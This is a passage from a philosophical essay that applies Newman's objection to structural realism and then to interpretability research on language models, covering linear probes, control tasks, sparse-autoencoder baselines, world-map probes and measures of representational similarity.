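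Admitting only natural properties may also be too strict, because it can separate theories that differ only in wording. Suppose one theory implies that something is charged, and another implies that something is not neutral, where "neutral" just means "not charged". If we replace the theoretical terms and admit only natural properties, the first becomes "something has a certain natural property" and the second becomes "something lacks a certain natural property". If the only natural property belongs to everything, the first is true and the second is false. Dewar uses a case of this kind to argue that we must also admit whatever we can define from the natural relations.

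However, once we allow defined relations, we may end up allowing every relation again. Suppose three people have different heights. We can describe each of them, as the tallest, the middle one or the shortest, so we can define any list of pairs by describing its members. Melia and Saatsi make this point about qualitative properties, which depend on what things are like and not on which things they are. The point fails only when the objects are symmetrical, as when six people sit at a round table and "sits beside" is the only relation we have. Every automorphism of the ring must preserve whatever we define from that relation, so we can define only the actual seating out of the sixty possible rings. But if the six also differ in age, each has a unique description and we can define all sixty. Melia and Saatsi, whom Dewar quotes at length, think that worlds with enough symmetry to prevent this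 are extremely rare.

### Relations that hold by law

Newman's construction fits a relation to the actual facts. The list "Ann, Bob" may match the people wearing hats today, but it would not have changed if Ann had left her hat at home. Scientific theories, by contrast, usually describe properties that depend on one another. For instance, a law connects an electron's spin to the force on it in a magnetic field.

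Melia and Saatsi therefore propose writing such connections into the structural claim, which they regard as the best way to block Newman's objection. The structural realist can then claim that there is a property *X* such that, as a matter of physical law, a thing has *X* exactly when it has *G*, rather than just that there is a property that all and only the *G* things have. In symbols, the new claim is ∃*X* L ∀*x*(*Xx* ↔ *Gx*), where L means "it is physically necessary that". Other operators could express that one property depends on another, explains it or is independent of it.

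Their doubts about restricting the relations create a problem for this proposal. If they impose no restriction, *X* can be any property, including one put together from different pieces in different circumstances, and Dewar proves that Newman's problem then returns. The proof uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. A statement is physically necessary if it is true in every world the laws of physics allow.

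1. Suppose that in each of these worlds the observable facts fit the theory and there are the right number of things.
2. In each world, use Newman's construction to find relations that make the theory true there.
3. Let *X* be the relation that holds, in each world, between the things that the construction picked out in that world. If the theory needs several relations, do the same for each.

With these relations the theory is true in every physically possible world, so it is true as a matter of law. The modal claim is still stronger than the original one, because it requires the theory to fit what we would observe in all physically possible circumstances. But we again learn only how many unobservable things there are, though now in every possible world. In *Structural Realism or Modal Empiricism?*, Ruyant similarly argues that structural realism with modal relations collapses into modal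 empiricism, which is roughly the view that we learn from science about possible as well as actual observations. Ruyant suggests that modal empiricism could be the best position available.

A defender can object that *X* is a patchwork and not a single relation. She then needs a way to exclude patchworks, which brings back the restrictions that Melia and Saatsi rejected. Dewar tries admitting only relations that one definition picks out in every world, and gives an example of a patchwork that this is meant to exclude. One world contains two things, one with property *P* and one with *Q*. Another world contains a *P* thing, a *Q* thing and a third thing with neither property. The patchwork belongs to the *P* thing in the first world and to the *Q* thing in the second. Dewar claims in a draft that no definition covers both cases, but this one does: "has *P*, if everything has *P* or *Q*; otherwise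 has *Q*". The example works if we remove the third thing, which makes the two worlds exactly alike. So if definitions can be as long as we like, the restriction helps only where different worlds, or different things in them, fit exactly the same descriptions.

Some content is lost even when the restriction works. "By law, all ravens are black" becomes "there are two properties such that, by law, whatever has the first has the second", which is trivially true because we can choose the same property twice. Dewar concludes from a similar case that structural realists should specify when two theories have the same structure, instead of looking for one sentence that captures a theory's structural content. For example, two theories might have the same structure when each can be translated into the other and the two translations reverse each other.

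Smithson objects on different grounds, arguing that claims about laws fail both of his conditions. Physicists once thought Newton's law of gravitation applied to any two massive bodies, but they now know it breaks down for extremely massive ones. Fresnel's equations fail for very intense light. The equations survived as approximations, but the claim that they hold by law did not. Claims about laws also lack justification, because someone who knew only a theory's structure and its observable consequences could not tell whether to write "by physical law" or, as with water and H₂O, "with strict necessity". She would need to know what the properties were.

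The historical half of this complaint may apply to the equations as well as to the laws. If an equation holds only for moderate masses, it is false that it holds without exception, just as it is false that it is a law. A structural realist who accepts the equation as approximately right within limits can try to treat the law in the same way. Smithson replies that physicists have revised the limits as well, but those revisions also affect the equations. His point about justification is harder to answer.

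### A relation we know directly

Newman's objection applies where we know nothing about a relation except its structure. Someone who sees that orange looks more like red than like green also knows what it is for two colours to look alike. Experiences are part of the world, so it seems we can name at least one relation in the world because we are directly acquainted with it.

David Chalmers defends a view of this kind in *Constructing the World* (2012). As Bueno and Meier explain, he distinguishes pure structuralism, which describes the world in logical vocabulary alone, from a weak structuralism that adds a few words for basic relations, such as similarity between experiences. He asks whether we could in principle work out all truths about the world from truths stated in such a vocabulary. He thinks Newman's objection defeats this thesis for logical vocabulary alone but leaves it open once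 we add words for relations.

The difficulty is that our acquaintance with relations among our experiences does not extend to relations among their unperceived causes. Suppose we know exactly how alike any two of six colour experiences are. This settles which ring the experiences form under similarity, but not which relation holds between the six unperceived events that caused them, since all sixty rings exist on those events too. Ketland showed more generally that a theory that names only the relations among observable things implies nothing about unobservable things except their number. Another version of the reply holds that experiences are events in the brain, so we know the inner quality of a few physical events. But knowing the quality of some events does not tell us how other events are related.

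The natural answer is that some relations hold both among things we experience and among things we do not. Ketland split "part of" into several relations, but the phrase more plausibly means the same for molecules as for thumbs. Dewar reports that, for this reason, Melia and Saatsi think a structural realist may keep "is part of", "is located in" and "has velocity" rather than replace them with "some relation". Dewar compares this to shuffling deckchairs, because Newman's construction still applies to every term we replace. Melia and Saatsi agree that such theories sometimes constrain the unobservable world too little. Still, a theory that keeps these three terms can imply a great deal about how unobservable things are composed and how they move, even if its claims about charge have no content.

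This reply becomes harder to defend the further we extend the relation beyond what we experience. No later theory is likely to overturn the judgement that orange looks like red. But once we apply relations learned from experience to distant or very small things, we face the pessimistic induction again. For example, people took for granted that two distant events are either simultaneous or not, but after relativity, physicists accepted that the answer depends on the observer's motion. We also have to explain why we have direct knowledge of these relations and not others, an explanation Newman had already demanded of Russell.

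### What scientific success supports

Smithson thinks that structural realists do not need any of these additions, because their usual argument for structural realism already contains a claim that goes beyond structure. A structural realist in Fresnel's time would have pointed to the bright spot as evidence that Fresnel was right about the structure of light. His success in predicting the spot would be a miracle unless unobservable relations had the structure he described and causally explained the spot. She therefore believes both that certain relations have this structure and that the no-miracles argument supports their existence. The relations that Newman constructs also have the structure, but they have nothing to do with the theory's success.

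To express this, Smithson introduces a predicate *N*, which applies to a fact if the no-miracles argument provides direct evidence for it. He applies it to a toy version of Mendel's genetics, which implies that a pea plant with a tall gene will be tall. In the amended structural claim, this becomes the statement that all pea plants with a certain unobservable property are tall, and that the no-miracles argument provides direct evidence that they are. *N* must keep its meaning, because if we replaced it with "some property of facts", we could construct a suitable property as easily as we constructed the relations.

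Smithson uses the word "direct" to answer an objection. A theory's success might be evidence that it is right about how many unobservable things there are. Given that number, Newman's construction supplies the relations, so the success would also support the structural claim, though only trivially. Smithson replies that this reverses the order of the evidence. Astronomers infer that there are eight planets from evidence for a certain arrangement of them, rather than first learning that there are eight and then inferring that some arrangement exists.

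Another objection takes the form of a dilemma. If success supports the existence of one particular property, we seem to know which property it is, and we have given up structural realism. If it supports many, Newman's artificial properties may be among them. Smithson denies that the first alternative has this consequence. The evidence can point to one property without revealing its nature, just as a detective can be sure that someone left the footprints without knowing who it was. (He also answers the second. Success may lend some support to each of several candidate properties, but only one of them actually exists in nature, and Newman's relations need not be among the candidates.)

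This is a good answer to Psillos, since it explains how we could single out relations without first knowing what they are like. But it is less modest than Smithson suggests. The first premise of his formal no-miracles argument is that a theory's success would be a miracle if the theory did not correctly identify "the structure of the unobservable world". He acknowledges in a footnote that this presupposes a single such structure. But Newman proved that a set of things has every structure its size allows. We can speak of "the" structure only if some relations count and others do not, and for Smithson the ones that count are those that causally explain what we observe. The structural realist therefore has to understand causal explanation as more than "some relation or other", or the objection will apply to it as well.

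Smithson himself acknowledges another drawback, that the no-miracles argument is controversial. Bas van Fraassen argues that current theories are successful because scientists discard the unsuccessful ones. Alan Musgrave answers that this may explain why surviving theories are generally successful but not why a particular theory succeeds. Other critics object that we don't know what proportion of theories are approximately true to begin with. If only one in a thousand is, and false theories pass a demanding test one time in twenty, then about fifty false theories will pass for every true one, and success will be poor evidence of truth. Worrall has replied to this criticism. Smithson takes no side, and claims only that Newman's objection fails if the no-miracles argument is sound.

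### Is a supplemented structuralism still structuralism?

Critics, including Psillos, object that such replies abandon the spirit of structural realism. If we can know that certain relations are natural, lawful, or like the ones we experience, then we can know more about the unobservable world than its structure.

Bueno and Meier accept this and say that pure structuralism has to be given up. They argue that structuralism makes very little sense without some indication of what its structures are about. They also quote Steven French and Juha Saatsi, who argued in 2006 that nobody had ever held a purely structural view of theories. On French and Saatsi's account, the variables in a physical theory refer to physical properties, and it must make sense to speak of their values at one time and of how these change. Not every collection of the right size meets that condition. Smithson agrees that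 the pure view is a straw man, and he concedes that structural realists' position cannot be saved if they may make only structural claims about unobservable things.

The history does not fully support this. Carnap did aim at purely structural descriptions, and his attempt to classify foundedness as a concept of logic makes sense as a way to keep them pure. Russell told Newman that he had never really meant that we know only structure, but admitted that he had said so. Some later structural realists did keep the ordinary content of a theory's observational terms. Zahar defends the Ramsey sentence on this ground, and says that those who call it trivial ignore the central role of observation in science. This view is impure, but it leaves the relations among unobservable things as unspecified as Russell did, so it doesn't answer Newman's objection to that part of the theory. To answer it, an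 impure structuralism must add something that applies to those relations.

Whether such an addition is consistent with structural realism depends on why someone became a structural realist. Worrall became one because equations survive when theories change. He can accept a further claim about unobservable relations if that claim is also likely to survive, and Smithson's reply relies only on an argument Worrall already uses. Russell became one because he thought that we reach unperceived events only by inference from our percepts, and that such inferences reveal only structure. Someone who accepts Russell's argument can't also claim direct knowledge of even one relation between unperceived events, because that knowledge would be a counterexample to it.

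## Is it enough to allow only simple mappings from activations to the structure?

Reading (b) of the researcher's claim was that some permitted map carries the six colour vectors onto a ring. This restricts the relations inside the network, because two vectors count as neighbours only if a permitted map places them side by side. If she permits every one-to-one map, Newman's proof applies unchanged. Requiring the map to be continuous doesn't help, because in two or more dimensions a continuous one-to-one map can carry any six points to any other six. The usual restriction is to linear maps, in which each output coordinate is a weighted sum of the activations.

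### Linear maps can fit any ring

Linear maps can be just as permissive. Vectors are linearly independent if none is a weighted sum of the others. Suppose *N* activation vectors *v*₁, …, *v*_N are linearly independent, and choose any *N* target points *t*₁, …, *t*_N.

1. Each vector *v*ᵢ has a part at right angles to everything that we can build from the other vectors. Let *g*ᵢ(*x*) measure how far a vector *x* extends in that direction, scaled so that *g*ᵢ(*v*ᵢ) = 1. Then *g*ᵢ is linear, and it is 0 for all the other vectors.
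2. Define *L*(*x*) = *g*₁(*x*)*t*₁ + … + *g*_N(*x*)*t*_N.
3. *L* is linear. For *x* = *v*ᵢ every term except one disappears, so *L*(*v*ᵢ) = *t*ᵢ.

This proof uses only the linear independence of the vectors, much as Newman's used only the number of things in a set. Six colour vectors in a layer of 768 units are linearly independent unless they happen to satisfy an exact linear relation, whether or not the network has been trained. If the targets are the corners of a regular hexagon, one linear map puts the colours in hue order, and 59 others produce the 59 other rings. So the existence of a linear map from the vectors onto the hue ring does not distinguish that ring from any other.

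The proof fails when the vectors are linearly dependent. If orange's vector lies halfway between those of red and yellow, every linear map must also send orange to the point halfway between the points for red and yellow. *N* vectors in *d* dimensions have at least *N* − *d* such dependencies, and a linear map can fit a structure exactly only if the structure satisfies all of them. The claim that a linear map fits the structure therefore gains content as the number of items rises above the number of dimensions.

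### Cover's count

The information theorist Thomas Cover published a count in 1965 that makes this precise for the simplest kind of probe. Suppose the probe only has to sort *N* items into two classes, such as warm and cool colours, according to which side of a flat boundary through the origin they fall on. There are 2^*N* ways to label the items. If no *d* or fewer of the vectors are linearly dependent, the number of labellings that some boundary produces is

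*C*(*N*, *d*) = 2 × [ C(*N*−1, 0) + C(*N*−1, 1) + … + C(*N*−1, *d*−1) ],

where C(*n*, *k*) inside the brackets is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*.

We can derive this by adding one point at a time. Every labelling that a boundary can produce for the first *N* points extends to at least one labelling of *N* + 1 points. It extends to two exactly when a boundary that produces that labelling can pass through the new point, because a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. Boundaries that must pass through the new point behave like boundaries in a space with one dimension fewer, so *C*(*N*+1, *d*) = *C*(*N*, *d*) + *C*(*N*, *d*−1). The formula follows from this recurrence and the fact that a single point has two labellings.

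For six colours in 768 dimensions, all 64 labellings are possible. In three dimensions 32 are possible, and in two dimensions only 12. When *N* = 2*d*, the count is always exactly half of all labellings, and in large spaces the change around this threshold is abrupt. With 768 dimensions the threshold is 1,536 items. With 10% fewer items, a flat boundary can produce more than 99.99% of the labellings, and with 10% more it can produce about one in ten thousand. (These figures are for perfect separation. A probe that may make some mistakes can match more labellings.)

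The researcher can also test her map on new items. Newman's construction copies a list of matches, so it doesn't determine where a seventh colour should go. If she fits a linear map to some colours and it puts others in the right places, she has learned something neither proof guarantees. The usual fitting methods predict a new item's position using only the inner products between its vector and those of the training items. Success on new items is therefore indirect evidence about a specific relation between activation vectors.

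### Control tasks

Testing a probe on new items is less demanding if they resemble the ones it was trained on. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, examined this problem with ELMo, an early language model that gives each word in a sentence its own vector. Their probes had to name each word's part of speech, using 45 tags such as "plural noun". For comparison, they created a control task by randomly assigning each distinct word one of the 45 tags and using that tag wherever the word occurred. The random tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's tag.

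On unseen sentences, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer, which can also learn non-linear maps, scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The difference, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other. When the task was to find the word that each word grammatically depends on, the one-hidden-layer probe did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

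Whether a linear probe can fit random tags depends more on the number of distinct words than on the number of occurrences, because occurrences of the same word have similar vectors and share a tag. A few common words also make up much of any text. So Cover's count does not rule out a linear probe fitting random tags, even though the probes learned from almost a million words and ELMo's vectors have only 1,024 dimensions. A researcher who counts her items to show that her claim has content should count only those that could have varied independently.

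Hewitt and Liang also probed a network that had learned nothing about context, which they made by passing ELMo's trained word vectors through layers with random weights. A linear probe on the result scored 96.3% on parts of speech, compared with 96.6% for ELMo's second trained layer. The two differed more in selectivity, which was 20.6 points for the random layers and 31.4 for the trained one. Hewitt and Liang take this as evidence that probes on the random layers relied more on recognising individual words.

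### How much information, and how easy to extract?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that preferring weak probes is a mistake. To measure how much information activations carry about grammar, we should use the best probe we can train, because any probe gives only a lower bound. They also saw no reason to penalise memorisation, since part of knowing a language is having memorised its words.

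They then proved that this question can be answered before anyone trains a probe. Processing a sentence cannot add information about its grammar. If different sentences always receive different vectors, no information is lost either, because we could in principle recover the sentence from its vectors. The vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. The proof requires only that the encoding be one-to-one, so it also covers untrained networks that meet this condition. The result parallels, for information, what happens when every one-to-one map is permitted.

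Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should study how easy the information is to extract, though they did not offer a measure of this. Their experiments in eleven languages suggest that a probe's success may depend little on the network's use of context. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. Their estimates of information about parts of speech were higher for BERT in only five of the languages, and always by less than 9%. For grammatical dependencies, BERT's largest advantage was 12%, in English.

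Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure of the effort involved. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activation vectors, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. She can train a probe, send a description of it, and then send any corrections Bob needs. A short description of the probe is enough if the labels follow a simple pattern in the activations, but random labels require a long description or many corrections. In a second version, Alice sends the labels in batches and both of them retrain a probe after each batch, so the message is short if the probe learns from few examples.

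In Hewitt and Liang's tagging task, this measure separated real tags from random ones even where accuracy was higher on the random ones. On ELMo's context-independent word vectors, a probe with two hidden layers scored 96.3% on the random tags and 93.7% on the real ones, but the description length was 267 kilobits for the random tags and 163 for the real ones. Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings on these vectors. Accuracy was higher on the random tags under eight of them, while description length was shorter for the real tags under all ten.

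Description length distinguished trained from random networks less sharply. For the first layer, the part-of-speech labels in a larger dataset needed 209 kilobits with the trained network and 273 with random weights. In one case the order was reversed: to say whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the first version of the code needed 56.8 kilobits with ELMo's second trained layer and 54.3 with a random one. (The version that sends labels in batches gave the expected order, 55 and 65.)

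### Random baselines since 2022

High selectivity is weaker evidence about a representation than the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests. The survey still presents control tasks as a check on probes, and says that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". *Probing via Prompting* (2022) had already questioned the assumption that only the probe can learn a control task. Its method, which reads a property off a model by prompting it, scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones, although the paper's other tests indicated that the method itself learned less than ordinary probes do. One explanation is that a random tag depends on which word it belongs to, and activations encode word identity. If so, selectivity partly measures how easily a probe can identify words.

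Researchers can avoid some of this ambiguity by designing a control for the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed when copied into another run. Early states succeeded more often than late ones, so a probe might do well just by detecting a state's position. One control shuffled the success labels only among states at the same position. Probes were scored on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

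The same questions arise for sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to find structure without choosing labels in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call each dictionary entry a latent and hope it corresponds to a recognisable concept. To score a latent automatically, they ask a language model to describe the texts that activate it, then test whether a model can use the description to predict where the latent is active.

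Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with randomised weights. The automated interpretability scores were similar for trained and randomised networks in many settings, particularly with the larger models. In another control, they gave each word a new random input vector every time it occurred, and scores fell to about chance. The score therefore seems to depend heavily on words having consistent input vectors, and randomised networks largely preserve that consistency.

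The trained and randomised networks still differed in a way that the score did not reflect. In the randomised networks, latents tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens (words or pieces of words) at every layer. In the trained networks, they responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as we would expect if those layers encode more abstract features. So the baseline shows that a high average score is poor evidence that sparse autoencoders have found something the network learned, but it does not show that they find nothing of that kind.

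Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. On activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, the partly random autoencoders came close to fully trained ones in automatic interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and in how well single latents matched known concepts (0.69 against 0.72). For Gemma the dictionary had 73,728 entries, so there were many chances for some entry to match any given concept. One of the three baselines was only loosely random, because it let each direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. Such a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to its starting point, which leaves considerable room for learning.

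Their artificial data provide clearer evidence because they knew which directions had produced it. They built 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 directions, with about 20 active at a time. When the directions were equally common, one standard type of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variation but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions, while another type recovered 99.9%. When some directions were much rarer than others, the second type recovered 43% and the other types 7–9%, though all of them explained about 71% of the variation. A dictionary can therefore rebuild activations fairly well without containing the directions that produced them.

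### A map of the world

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, made one of the best-known claims of type (b). They gave the names of places to Llama-2 language models, recorded the activation vector at the last token of each name, and fitted linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. They trained only the probes on coordinates. Their world dataset had 39,585 places, and the activation vectors had from 4,096 dimensions in the smallest model to 8,192 in the largest. On held-out places, the probe for the largest model explained 91% of the variation in coordinates. The figure was 86% for places in the United States and 36% for 19,838 places in New York City.

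The world dataset has 4.8 places per activation dimension, even for the largest model, so a linear map could not fit every possible assignment of coordinates to places. But if we assigned coordinates at random and fitted an unrestricted linear probe to all the places, it would still explain about 8,192/39,585, or 21%, of the variation in the coordinates. For New York the figure would be 41%, which is more than the probe for the real coordinates explained on held-out places. Gurnee and Tegmark's results are informative because they come from held-out places, where a probe fitted to random coordinates would explain nothing.

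Even so, the model might not contain a map. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that it might have only a separate direction for each country. The probe could then learn the latitude and longitude of each country from the training places and put every new place at the centre of its country. It would do well on held-out places, but the arrangement of the countries would come entirely from the labels. This is again the linear counterpart of Newman's proof, with countries in place of colours. A linear probe can send independent country directions to any points, so it would learn an atlas with the countries shuffled just as well as the real one.

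To test whether the probe relied only on a separate direction for each country, Gurnee and Tegmark left out whole countries during training. For each place, they measured error as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was, so guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the probe had seen no places in the country. If there were only separate country directions, the error should have been near 0.5. The probes usually put the missing country in the right direction relative to other places, but not in its exact position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a learned map, since a hierarchy of larger and smaller regions could produce the same result. When they left out boroughs of New York, the error was 0.433, little better than guessing. When the probe predicted historical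 figures' years of death, leaving out a whole century hardly changed the error (0.115 and 0.119).

The robustness checks in the main text do not include an untrained network. About a quarter of the places in the world dataset had a state or province in their names, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". An untrained network would probably carry some trace of the word "Iowa" to the end of the name, and a probe could learn where Iowa is. Testing a probe on an untrained network would show how much of the 91% comes from such clues. Leaving countries out of the probe's training data partly deals with the problem, because the names of those countries' provinces would also be new to the probe.

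### Why should the map be simple?

Newman required anyone who answers him by restricting the relations to give evidence that the restriction excludes some structures and a reason to think that the relations it admits are the important ones. A study can provide that evidence by using many items, held-out tests and well-chosen controls. Gurnee and Tegmark's results for countries and centuries could have turned out otherwise, so they show something about Llama-2 that Newman's construction does not guarantee.

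Allowing only simple maps is harder to justify, because whether a map is linear depends on how we describe the activations. Take any one-to-one map from the activation space to another space, however complicated, and use its outputs as new coordinates for the activations. In these coordinates the map is the identity, so it is linear. Description length has the same limitation, since Alice and Bob must agree beforehand on a family of probes and apply it to the activations in some particular form. If we prefer maps that are simple in the network's own coordinates, we therefore assume that adding and scaling its activations has a special significance, much as Lewis assumed that some properties are natural.

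A linear probe's success cannot justify this assumption on its own. Gurnee and Tegmark found that non-linear probes did barely better than linear ones (93% against 91% for the world dataset). They took this as strong evidence that the models represent space and time linearly, "or at the very least" that a linear probe can decode them, but only the weaker conclusion follows. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) call the general assumption the linear representation hypothesis. They argue that there is no prior reason to expect it to hold, because networks compute non-linear functions, and they cite evidence that some concepts are encoded non-linearly. They also show that the problem returns in causal tests if alignment maps can be arbitrarily complex.

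A better reason would come from how the network works. For example, the next layer usually begins by taking weighted sums of the activations, so it can use linearly encoded information immediately. This gives us some reason to expect linear encoding. But a structure may be present even when a linear probe fails to find it, because later layers can also use information that takes several steps to extract. The researcher can report that a linear map puts new colours in the right places without taking a position on how networks encode information. But if she concludes that the network contains the colour ring, and would deny it if only a complicated map worked, she is assuming that networks encode information simply. She needs a reason for that assumption other than the match she has found.

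## Does fixing a distance between activations give the claim content?

Reading (c) of the researcher's claim was that cosine similarity arranges the six colour vectors in a ring, in hue order. Newman's proof does not guarantee this, because it works by defining a suitable relation, and reading (c) already specifies the relation. Whether the colours form this ring depends on the fifteen cosines between the six vectors.

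If the similarities always formed a ring and all 60 possible rings were equally likely, cosine similarity would give the hue order one time in 60. The chance is lower for arbitrary vectors, because their similarities may not form a ring. Suppose red, orange and yellow have nearly the same vector, and green, blue and purple nearly share a different one. Each colour is then most similar to the other two in its group, so linking each colour to its two most similar colours gives two separate triangles.

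### Measuring agreement

Exact agreement is unlikely in real networks, so researchers measure how closely two geometries agree. Suppose systems A and B each assign a vector to each of the same *m* items. A and B may be two networks, or a network and a chart of the colours people see.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, calculates the distance *d*(*i*, *j*) between every two items in each system and correlates the two lists:

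RSA = corr( *d*_A(*i*, *j*), *d*_B(*i*, *j*) ), over all pairs *i* < *j*.

Many studies use only the order of the distances. Kendall's τ, for example, is the share of all pairs of distances that have the same order in both systems, minus the share that have a different order.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses inner products instead. We subtract the average vector from every vector in a system and let *K*(*i*, *j*) be the inner product of the results for items *i* and *j*. Then

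CKA = Σ *K*_A(*i*, *j*) *K*_B(*i*, *j*) / √( Σ *K*_A(*i*, *j*)² × Σ *K*_B(*i*, *j*)² ),

where each sum covers all *i* and *j*. The maximum is 1.

Procrustes distance measures how well we can lay one set of points over the other. We centre both sets, scale each so that its squared lengths add up to 1, and look for the best rotation or reflection *Q*:

*P* = min over *Q* of √( Σ |*a*ᵢ − *Q b*ᵢ|² ).

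Here *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the two vectors for item *i*, and a perfect match gives 0.

CKA, Procrustes distance and RSA with ordinary distances stay the same if we rotate, reflect, shift or uniformly enlarge either system. RSA with cosine similarity can change if we shift a system, but not if we lengthen or shorten individual vectors. If RSA uses only the order of the distances, it also stays the same under any change to the distances that preserves their order. All three measures can change under some linear maps, such as a stretch in one direction. This makes them stricter than a linear probe, which can undo such a stretch.

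Some studies use a simpler score, nearest-neighbour overlap. This is the share of an item's *k* nearest neighbours in A that are also among its *k* nearest in B, averaged over all items. It depends only on which items are neighbours, not on how far apart they are.

Suppose a reference system places red, orange and yellow on a line at 0, 2 and 5, system B places them at 0, 2 and 20, and system C places them at 0, 3 and 5. Even with only three items, these measures can disagree about whether B or C is closer to the reference.

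| Measure | B | C | Closer system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RSA (Kendall's τ, ordinary distances) | 1 | 0.33 | B |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap (*k* = 1) | 1 | 0.67 | B |
| CKA | 0.90 | 0.95 | C |
| Procrustes distance (0 is best) | 0.32 | 0.23 | C |

B moves yellow far away but keeps the three distances in the same order. C roughly preserves the spacing but puts orange closer to yellow than to red. With more items, agreement on order and agreement on spacing can differ much more. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that two systems can agree exactly on the order of all distances while their CKA is close to zero.

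### Colour words in 2021

Abdou and colleagues' experiment on colour words is an early test of a claim like (c). It used large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, which are now mainly of historical interest. The colour data came from 51 speakers of American English, who had each named 330 colour chips. For each of the 18 most common terms, Abdou and colleagues averaged the CIELAB positions of the chips that speakers had given that name. They measured the agreement between rankings described earlier with Kendall's τ over the 153 pairs of these terms.

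With the colour terms in simple sentences, BERT's best layer scored 0.24, which means that, ignoring ties, BERT matched CIELAB on 62% of the comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. ELECTRA reached 0.23. With the terms on their own, the best layers scored 0.16 for BERT, 0.13 for ELECTRA and 0.33 for RoBERTa. Shuffling the colour positions gave no significant correlation, so the match was probably not due to chance. But the context-free fastText vectors also scored 0.23.

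The scores are also limited evidence for a ring. Abdou and colleagues report that broad groupings produced the higher correlations. In both BERT and CIELAB, for instance, violet was near purple, lavender and pink, and far from olive and black. But they found no consistent agreement on the order within such groups, and a ring depends on that local order.

Williams calls these correspondences modest but statistically significant, which seems right. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) make the stronger claim that studies of colour and direction show that language models meet the condition set by structural theories of representation. On these theories, a representation must mirror the structure of what it represents. If mirroring means isomorphism of the similarity orderings, τ would have to be 1. A defender of the structural account therefore has to say how much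 agreement is enough, as well as which distance to use.

### Do different networks share a geometry?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of real things. Images and texts are like different shadows of one world, so networks that learn enough from either should arrive at similar representations. They also argue that the more tasks a model must perform, the fewer representations are good enough for all of them, so more general models have less room to differ.

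Their hypothesis is not purely structural. They describe a representation by its kernel, the table of inner products between its vectors, and measure agreement between kernels by nearest-neighbour overlap. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more test tasks agreed more with one another. They also took captioned images from Wikipedia and compared each image's neighbours in a vision model with its caption's neighbours in a language model. Language models that predicted text better tended to have neighbours that overlapped more with those in vision models.

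*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", but says there is no consensus on what the representations converge to. The overlap between images and text is small, however. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA. Among 1,024 image–caption pairs, the two models shared an average of 1.35 of the ten nearest neighbours, an overlap of 0.135. Chance would give about 0.01.

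Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that CKA is above zero even for unrelated representations, and that it rises with the number of dimensions relative to the number of items. Some of the networks they compared had eight times as many dimensions as items. Researchers also tend to report the best score over all pairs of layers, which gives deeper networks more chances of a high score. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the pairing of images and captions and recalculated the best score each time. They then set a threshold *c* that the shuffled scores rarely exceeded and rescaled the real score *s* to (*s* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), or to zero if *s* was below *c*.

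This correction reduced the correlation between a language model's capability and its agreement with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance. For nearest-neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which items are near each other but not on the distances between them, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. However, a correlation of 0.45 is still some way above zero.

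Koepke and colleagues doubt that even the neighbours in vision and language models match in detail. When they searched for neighbours among 15 million items instead of 1,024, the overlap for the ten nearest fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are roughly the nearest 1%, and may include items that are only vaguely similar. Among millions of items, the nearest neighbour of a car may be a car in the same pose in a vision model, but a caption about the same make of car in a language model. A larger collection does not always reduce overlap this much, since pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still overlapped by 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. When they counted the nearest 1% at every size, the overlap between images and text remained stable. The two kinds of model seem to match on broad similarity, but not on finer distinctions.

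The evidence for the trend with capability is also weaker than it was in 2024. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models. When they measured capability by reasoning benchmarks, recent models did not continue the earlier trend. The trend partly continued when they used tests closer to next-word prediction.

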